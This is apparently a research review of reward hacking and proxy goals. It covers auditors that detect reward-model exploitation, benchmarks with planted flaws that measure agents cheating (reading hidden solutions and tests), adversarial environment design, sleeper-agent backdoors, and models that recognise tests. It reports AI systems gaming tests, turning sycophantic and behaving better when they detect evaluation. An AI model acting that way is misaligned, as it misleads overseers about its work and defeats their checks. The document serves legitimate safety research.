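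In the first stage, the reward model stays fixed. A hacker learns to write answers that score highly without alerting an *auditor*, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred. Its examples of exploitation come from the hacker, but some of the hacker's high-scoring answers may simply be good, so the program rates how suspicious each one is:

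S = (1 − C) × G

G is how much higher the hacker's answer scores than the one people preferred, divided by how much higher the preferred answer scores than a rejected one. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the hacker's answer matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, within the reward model's internal representation. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. If the rejected, preferred and hacker's answers score 1, 2 and 4, G is 2. S is then 0.2 when C is 0.9 and 1.8 when C is 0.1. The higher value of S indicates an answer that scores highly for reasons unrelated to what people liked.

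In the second stage, a new model trains on the reward multiplied by A^γ, where A is the auditor's probability and γ sets the size of the reduction. Beigi and colleagues tested 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with high rewards. The reward model's averages were 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploitative ones, while the auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, answers with those auditor probabilities would keep about 79% and 4% of their reward.

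The next table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Code that games its tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
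| Success on hidden coding tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor removed nearly all the sycophancy that ordinary training had added, with little loss of helpfulness. It was less successful with code, where gaming remained well above its starting level. The method in the "retrained reward model" column is the closest comparison to a fixer, because it uses the hacker's answers to correct the reward model itself. The reward model was corrected only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether an auditor would do better than repeated corrections.

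An auditor trained to detect sycophancy also detected needlessly long answers fairly well, and vice versa. Auditors did only slightly better than guessing when trained on either of these and tested on code, or the reverse. The hacker's behavior transferred more readily than the auditor's detection did. Training the hacker only to game code raised its sycophancy from 36% to 59%.

The method needs access to the reward model's internal activity and relies on sound human preferences. If people preferred flattering answers, the auditor could learn to treat flattery as genuine. Beigi and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the genuine examples against separate measures for each task, so this method also needed a second source of judgement.

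### Planting flaws to measure cheating

Judging whether a passing attempt exploited a flaw in the task is slow for people and unreliable for language models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant the flaws themselves. For each flaw, they write a rule that returns 1 when an action exploits it and 0 otherwise, so a program can count exploits without a judge.

The tests used 21 text games. Some single-player games had a hidden file with the answer or a bug in the code. In two-player games, an agent could find its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Nobody told the twelve models to cheat. Measured over runs of three games, the average rate of exploitation was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The type of flaw made a large difference. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer but exploited bugs in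 28% of runs. In further tests with five models, harder games usually led to more cheating, and an explicit ban reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 Terminal Bench tasks and measured how often agents accessed those files. Without a warning, the rate ranged from 22.7% of runs for Kimi K3 to 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general warning against unintended shortcuts reduced the rate for four of the five models but raised Gemini's to 59.8%. An instruction naming the forbidden folder, which a designer can write only after finding the flaw, stopped three models from accessing it at all, but GLM-5.2 still did so in 4.5% of runs and Gemini in 16.3%.

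These rates are a lower bound on cheating in the sense that the method detects only planted exploits. They may also include behaviour that is less deceptive than the label suggests. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, but the program still counted this as an exploit.

Planted flaws share the strength and the limitation of planted proxies in mazes. Two other evaluations of cheating included four of the five models. These four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in the evaluation where the tasks' tests contradicted their instructions, and on at most 2% in the other.

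### What carries over from environment design

The solver has a similar job to PAIRED's antagonist, since its success shows that a task is possible. But one honest success shows only that one approach still works. The fixer may have blocked several others, a problem that the KernelBench reference solution failed to reveal.

Regret doesn't work as a search score here, because an exploit that earns full marks has zero regret, as did the robot that drove through lava. In the hacker-fixer experiments, a language-model judge or the hacker's instruction to cheat stands in for the true goal. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol both as an attacker and as the judge of whether attacks counted. If the model classifies a shortcut as legitimate, the reported attack rate excludes that shortcut, however often it works.

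Theorem 2 offers no guarantee here either, because it requires a correct reward and a defined level space. A hacker can write any program that the environment will run, so nobody can list the possible exploits or say how many remain. The loop's "robust" label means that one hacker has failed at a task three times in a row.

Repairing a verifier also leaves the agent unchanged. An agent that learned to cheat before the repair may keep looking for shortcuts, and training it on the repaired tasks could discourage this or lead it to new shortcuts. Zhong et al. and Zeng et al. measured attacks by existing models, but neither group trained an agent on the repaired tasks. Beigi et al. did train models on the corrected reward, but they froze the auditor first because they assumed that ordinary training would put less pressure on the auditor than the hacker had.

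## Can the adversary keep ahead of the learner's new proxies?

When an adversary trains a mouse on mazes with moved cheese, or a fixer repairs a verifier, the learner can no longer rely on one proxy. It may turn to the intended goal, or it may settle on another proxy that training doesn't yet penalize, in which case the adversary has to search again. For example, a mouse that has stopped going to the top-left corner might start going to dead ends if it has found most of its cheese in them.

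### Two times to compare

Let A be the number of training steps from when the learner starts following a proxy to when it gives that proxy up. In that time, the adversary has to find a level that separates the proxy from the true goal, then train the learner on such levels often enough to change its behaviour. Let L be the number of steps the learner then takes to settle on its next proxy. If there is always a next proxy:

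share of training spent following a proxy = A / (A + L)

If A is 6 million steps and L is 1 million (both invented values), the learner follows some proxy for 86% of training. Raising L to 60 million lowers that share to 9%. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary point and deploys the result would much prefer the slower learner.

But the slower learner could adopt and give up only 3 proxies in 200 million steps, compared with about 28 for the faster one. If there are a limited number of proxies that a learner might adopt, the faster learner may go through all of them during training. The slower one may look well behaved for most of the run and then make most of its mistakes later, if training continues.

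The sequence can also end early if the learner learns the intended goal and keeps pursuing it. This seems to have happened in the planted-proxy mazes whenever regret-based training worked, since those mice ended up going to the cheese.

### Proxies that a faster search can't expose

The adversary's speed matters only if it can generate a level that exposes the proxy.

| What the mouse does | What could expose it | What decides the outcome |
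|---|---|---|
| Goes to dead ends | A maze with the cheese in an open corridor, which the adversary can generate | How fast the adversary finds and uses such mazes |
| Goes to anything yellow, when only the cheese is yellow in the simulator | A yellow object outside the simulator | Whether someone widens the level space |
| Presses the sensor that awards the point and leaves the cheese | Nothing that the reward measures | Whether someone checks the outcome independently |

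Giving the adversary a new kind of edit can change which row a proxy belongs in. If the adversary could recolour objects, it could expose the yellow-seeking mouse, and the remaining question would be how quickly. The sensor-pressing mouse would still have zero regret in every maze, like the robot that drove through lava.

Regret-based training therefore removes the dead-end habit but not the other two. If it eventually removes every proxy it can expose, only the intended goal and the proxies it can't expose will remain. It doesn't favour those proxies over the intended goal, since they all have zero regret. Which one a network learns then depends on how easily it learns each, and the adversary has no control over that.

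### How long the search takes

We can estimate the search part of A from the settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues published for prioritized level replay. The figures here are calculated from those settings and are not results the paper reports.

Each cycle covers 256 mazes for 128 steps, or 32,768 steps in all, so the 200 million training steps make up about 6,100 training cycles. Replay runs two sampling cycles for every training cycle on average, so it samples about 3.1 million new mazes in a run, or one for every 64 training steps. If a share s of random mazes separates the proxy from the true goal:

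average wait for a separating maze = 64 / s training steps

| Share of separating mazes | Number sampled in a run | Average wait | Average wait if only 1 in 100 gets a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,250 | 6,400 steps | 640,000 steps |
| 0.1% | 3,125 | 64,000 steps | 6.4 million steps |
| 0.01% | about 310 | 640,000 steps | 64 million steps |
| 0.001% | about 31 | 6.4 million steps | 640 million steps |

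The third column assumes exact regret, which gives every separating maze a high score if the mouse ignores the cheese. The last column shows what could happen with sampled regret, where the mouse must first reach the moved cheese by luck. It assumes a 1% chance per attempt, and only one attempt per sampled maze because a mouse that stays in the corner uses up all 128 steps. At the lowest share, the average wait is more than three times the length of the run.

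This problem is likely to get worse with each new proxy, because by the second or third the mouse has learned to navigate well and seldom strays.

Once a separating maze reaches the top of the buffer, the mouse can train on it almost immediately. The published settings weight the top rank so heavily that one maze would take about 90% of the draws in a training cycle, if the program makes each draw independently. But a mouse can memorize a single maze, so it also needs variety. This may be why ACCEL, which makes edited copies of mazes, coped with the lowest share under exact regret, while replay did not always cope.

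### What favours the adversary

The minimax regret guarantee covers every proxy that some level can expose, so the adversary doesn't need a list of them. One level can also expose several proxies. A maze with cheese in the middle of a corridor penalizes an agent for going to the corner, to dead ends or to almost any other fixed place. The adversary may therefore need to find far fewer levels than there are proxies.

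However, the adversary can't prepare for the learner's next proxy. A maze that would expose a habit the mouse hasn't yet acquired has no regret now, so the search discards it unless the mouse also fails there for another reason.

The level buffer stores earlier mazes, which should stop the learner from going back to an old proxy, but it can lose the mazes needed for this. It keeps levels with high regret, and a maze no longer has any regret once the mouse has learned from it not to go to the corner, so new mazes can replace it. The buffer in these experiments held 4,096 mazes, and each sampling cycle offered 256 more. If all the new ones scored higher, they would replace the whole buffer in 16 cycles, or about 260,000 training steps. That is an extreme case, but at the lowest share of mazes with moved cheese, the adversary would then take 6.4 million steps to produce another.

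A permanent archive avoids this. Sygkounas and colleagues keep every level their adversary has selected and test every policy on every level, with 100 episodes for each pair. The tests take 10,000 episodes after 10 rounds and a million after 100, so the archive requires a lot of computation if the learner keeps finding new proxies.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also argue that as deep learning systems become more capable, they should become better at maximizing regret. A better adversary will find or build rare levels more easily and train the learner on them more often. If so, the method should improve along with the systems it is meant to control.

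This can only be true of an adversary that is itself a capable system. Replay's adversary is a random generator with a sorting rule, and a larger network wouldn't make its mazes any less random. The argument could apply to trained builders and language models that write levels, but the evidence for them is mixed. PAIRED's builder did worse than random generation with a good filter until Mediratta and colleagues repaired it. The maze experiments don't test the argument. Their more advanced adversaries did better, but they were more advanced because the researchers had supplied an editing step or an exact solver, not because their networks were more capable.

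An adversary that fails to expose the proxy may still greatly improve the learner's general skills, such as navigation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge a warning from earlier work that improving skills without correcting the goal could make matters worse, because a more skilled system would then pursue the wrong goal.

There is some evidence that the adversary doesn't have to be as capable as the learner. In the weak-to-strong hardening experiments, repairs to the verifiers that relied on a weaker model stopped many attacks by stronger models, though those models did not train against the repaired verifiers.

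### An equilibrium without a timetable

The guarantees for PAIRED and replay hold only at an equilibrium and don't cover whether or when training will reach one. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium. Its learner and adversary are both neural networks, and little theory exists for games in which both sides have such irregular objectives.

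Their alternative, NCC, simplifies the adversary, which now adjusts the probabilities of a fixed list of levels, raising them where the learner's regret is high. A bonus for spreading probability across levels gives the adversary a single best response to any policy. In the theory, every level also keeps a minimum probability, so old counterexamples never disappear.

This allows Monette and colleagues to prove a bound on the number of updates, up to a constant factor:

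Δℓ³ / (h²ε²) + 2ℓ³ / (hε⁴)

Here Δ measures how far the starting policy is from the best one, h is the weight of the bonus, and ℓ limits how abruptly the objective's slope can change. The tolerance ε sets how close to flat the objective must be at the final policy. Halving ε can multiply the bound by up to 16. The bound also rises steeply with the number of levels, N. The levels must share the probability, so the minimum for each is at most 1/N, which makes ℓ at least h × N. Where this term dominates, doubling N multiplies the bound by about eight.

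The proof also requires the adversary to learn faster than the learner. Its step size must exceed the learner's by a factor of roughly (ℓ/h)², which is at least N², or about 17 million for a list of 4,096 levels. This isn't a literal ratio of speeds, because the adversary's step size applies to probabilities and the learner's to network weights. Still, the proof secures convergence by slowing the learner, which developers who want to train quickly have little reason to do.

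Even then, the result is only a policy that small changes can't improve much. A mouse that rarely reaches moved cheese could satisfy this, because it would still rarely get there after a slight change in behaviour. The theorem also guarantees only that such a policy appears at some point during training, so the final policy may not be one. And it covers a fixed list of levels, so it leaves out the search for new ones, which takes up much of A when separating levels are rare.

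The practical version of NCC beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks, though none of the three had a planted proxy. This version departs from the theory and usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones. In standard mazes, where exact regret can be calculated, its agents did much better than the other methods' agents on the hardest solvable levels.

Without such control over speed, training could also cycle between proxies. Suppose a mouse learns to go to the left side of every maze. The adversary fills training with mazes that have cheese on the right, so the mouse learns to go right instead, and mazes with cheese on the left then have high regret. A mouse that sees the whole maze can escape this cycle by learning to look for the cheese, but the equilibrium results don't limit how many times it might switch sides first.

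### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that learners replace one proxy with another. Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, documented cases where reducing a classifier's reliance on one misleading cue increased its reliance on another. One test used pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were clues to the right label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, notes that tests usually confirm that a classifier avoids the known shortcuts without checking that it now relies on something relevant.

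*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out when this happens in a simplified linear model. Each cue adds evidence for a label, and a more reliable cue counts for more. A cue that agrees with the correct label in a fraction ρ of the training images has weight log(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

Suppose the car itself points to the right label in 90% of training images, the background in 80% and the nearby object in 95%. The weights are then about 2.20, 1.39 and 2.94. A designer can remove a cue's influence by randomizing it, for example by pasting in random backgrounds. The table shows the total evidence for the right label in images where the car itself points to that label. The classifier is wrong when the total is negative.

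| Test images | No cue randomized | Background randomized | Object randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 |
| Only the background misleads | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 |
| Only the object misleads | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 |
| Both cues mislead | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 |

Randomizing the background makes the classifier fail on images where only the object is misleading. It used to get these right because the background helped outweigh the object. But the worst total in the column rises from −2.13 to −0.75. Alavi proves that, in the model, randomizing another cue can lower the totals for particular groups of images but never lowers the worst total.

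This is encouraging for an adversary that looks for the worst case. A designer who tracks one proxy at a time might conclude that training isn't helping, even though the worst case is improving. The designer also doesn't need to remove every proxy. In the example, randomizing the object is enough, because the car then outweighs the background. Removing the strongest cues first takes the fewest steps. However, accuracy in the worst group can stay at zero until the last cue that has to be removed is gone, so the designer may see no benefit for a long time.

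In the model, this process can also be sensitive to mistakes. Suppose an automatic editor sometimes changes the car along with the background, but the image keeps its old label. With the object randomized and the background left alone, training in the example tolerates such mistakes in up to 12.5% of images. But a single mistake can be disastrous if the training data are otherwise free of noise and at least one shortcut remains. In a simulation with 1,000 images' worth of data, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training updates. An adversary that occasionally generates a level with the wrong reward might do similar damage.

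Alavi's simulations closely matched the theory when every training example was edited. When only half were, 35% of the predicted declines occurred, so partial editing may hide the effect. Highly nonlinear image networks also showed the predicted pattern. It is still unclear how well the additive rule describes other cases. *MiMu* (2025), a study of several shortcuts at once, suggests that a weak shortcut can reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, and calls for more research on how they interact. Unlike a classifier, an agent also chooses what it will see next, which gives it more ways to move from one proxy to another.

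### Proxies that appear as the learner improves

A proxy may do no harm until the learner is good enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this with nine flawed rewards across four tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured the true one, varying network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the decline came suddenly at a certain size.

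In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes, but the reward measured the cars' average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but it made the average commute much longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

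The flaw was hard to see in advance. In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were clearly positively correlated, even among the agents that exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector they reported did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one of five tasks.

More capability didn't always hurt. In one version of the video game, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also got higher game scores as their networks grew, although some exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start.

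These were faults in the reward, so a search for regret would have missed them however fast it was. But the same timing problem can occur with a correct reward. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the agent's habit of collecting unneeded shields became a problem only after it could destroy all the monsters. Until then, the levels that would expose the problem looked harmless. A low regret score applies only to the policy that played the level, so the adversary has to keep testing as the learner improves.

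Random sampling can expose new proxies automatically, but not always before training ends. If a new proxy becomes attractive 6.4 million steps before the end of training and one maze in 100,000 exposes it, the adversary has about a 37% chance of never sampling such a maze.

We can't infer how short L is from the sudden declines that Pan and colleagues found, because most of them appeared in comparisons of separately trained networks of different sizes. Within a single training run, the change might be gradual. When they trained a video-game agent for longer on another flawed reward, its true reward rose at first and then fell. In language models, exploitation can also spread between tasks, as it did from coding to sycophancy in Beigi and colleagues' reward-hacking model.

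### Learners that recognize tests

The generated levels may differ from the deployment environment in a way the learner can use as a cue. For example, the adversary's mazes might have randomly scattered walls, while the building where the mouse will work has rooms and corridors. The mouse could learn to always go to the cheese, or to go to the cheese when the walls are scattered and to the corner otherwise. Both policies have zero regret in every maze the adversary can make, so searching those mazes cannot distinguish them.

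Adversarial training can even sharpen such a distinction. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when a certain cue appeared. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training could teach the models to recognize the cue more precisely, which hid the behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often it would develop by itself.

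Later work found that models can develop the ability to recognize tests without anyone deliberately giving it to them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models distinguished evaluations from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people did. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognized a test. Neither study trained a learner against an environment-generating adversary, so they support only part of the worry.

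Even imperfect recognition slows the search. If a learner recognizes 95% of separating levels as tests and behaves well in them, the adversary has to rely on the other 5%, and the average wait becomes 20 times as long. At the lowest share in the earlier table, the wait would rise from 6.4 million to 128 million steps.

The designer's best response is probably to make generated levels resemble deployment. The designer can check this by training a separate classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds easily, the learner may be able to tell them apart too, and good behaviour in the generated levels is weak evidence about deployment. The planted-proxy experiments couldn't have detected this problem, because their test mazes came from the same generator as the separating mazes used in training.

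### When each side leads

The adversary has the advantage when levels that separate a proxy from the intended outcome are common or easy to copy, the regret estimate detects consistent failure, and old counterexamples stay available. It also helps if one level exposes many proxies. A search with exact regret in small mazes comes close to these conditions, and the adversary usually did well in it.

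The learner has the advantage when each proxy needs its own rare level, or when new abilities keep making new proxies attractive. A can grow far beyond the length of training if the learner fails so consistently that a separating level looks unsolvable, or if it recognizes the adversary's levels. A has no limit if the space lacks the necessary levels or the reward counts following the proxy as success.

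None of the experiments described in the preceding sections measured both A and L. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the share of separating mazes averaged over training, and the mice's behaviour at the end of training. In their longer runs, they tested the mice every 100 million steps, too rarely to time a switch from one proxy to another. Zeng and colleagues recorded successive exploits and repairs in language-model tasks, but they counted rounds, and the hacker didn't learn through training.

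Measuring A and L directly would require several planted proxies at once. In most training mazes, the cheese could be in the corner, on a dish and beside a lamp. Separate, equally rare sets of mazes would each move the cheese away from one of these landmarks. Every million steps, the experimenters would test a frozen copy of the mouse in mazes withheld from the adversary, and record when it starts and stops following each landmark. This would also show how often the mouse returns to an old proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based runs in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, so repeating the experiment many times would be practical.

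Repeating the experiment with larger networks for both the learner and the adversary would test the claim that better systems make better adversaries. If A shrinks relative to L as the networks grow, that would support the claim. The experimenters could also add a landmark that the adversary can never separate from the cheese. If mice choose the landmark more often after training has removed the other proxies, the search is driving them towards a proxy that the search can't expose.
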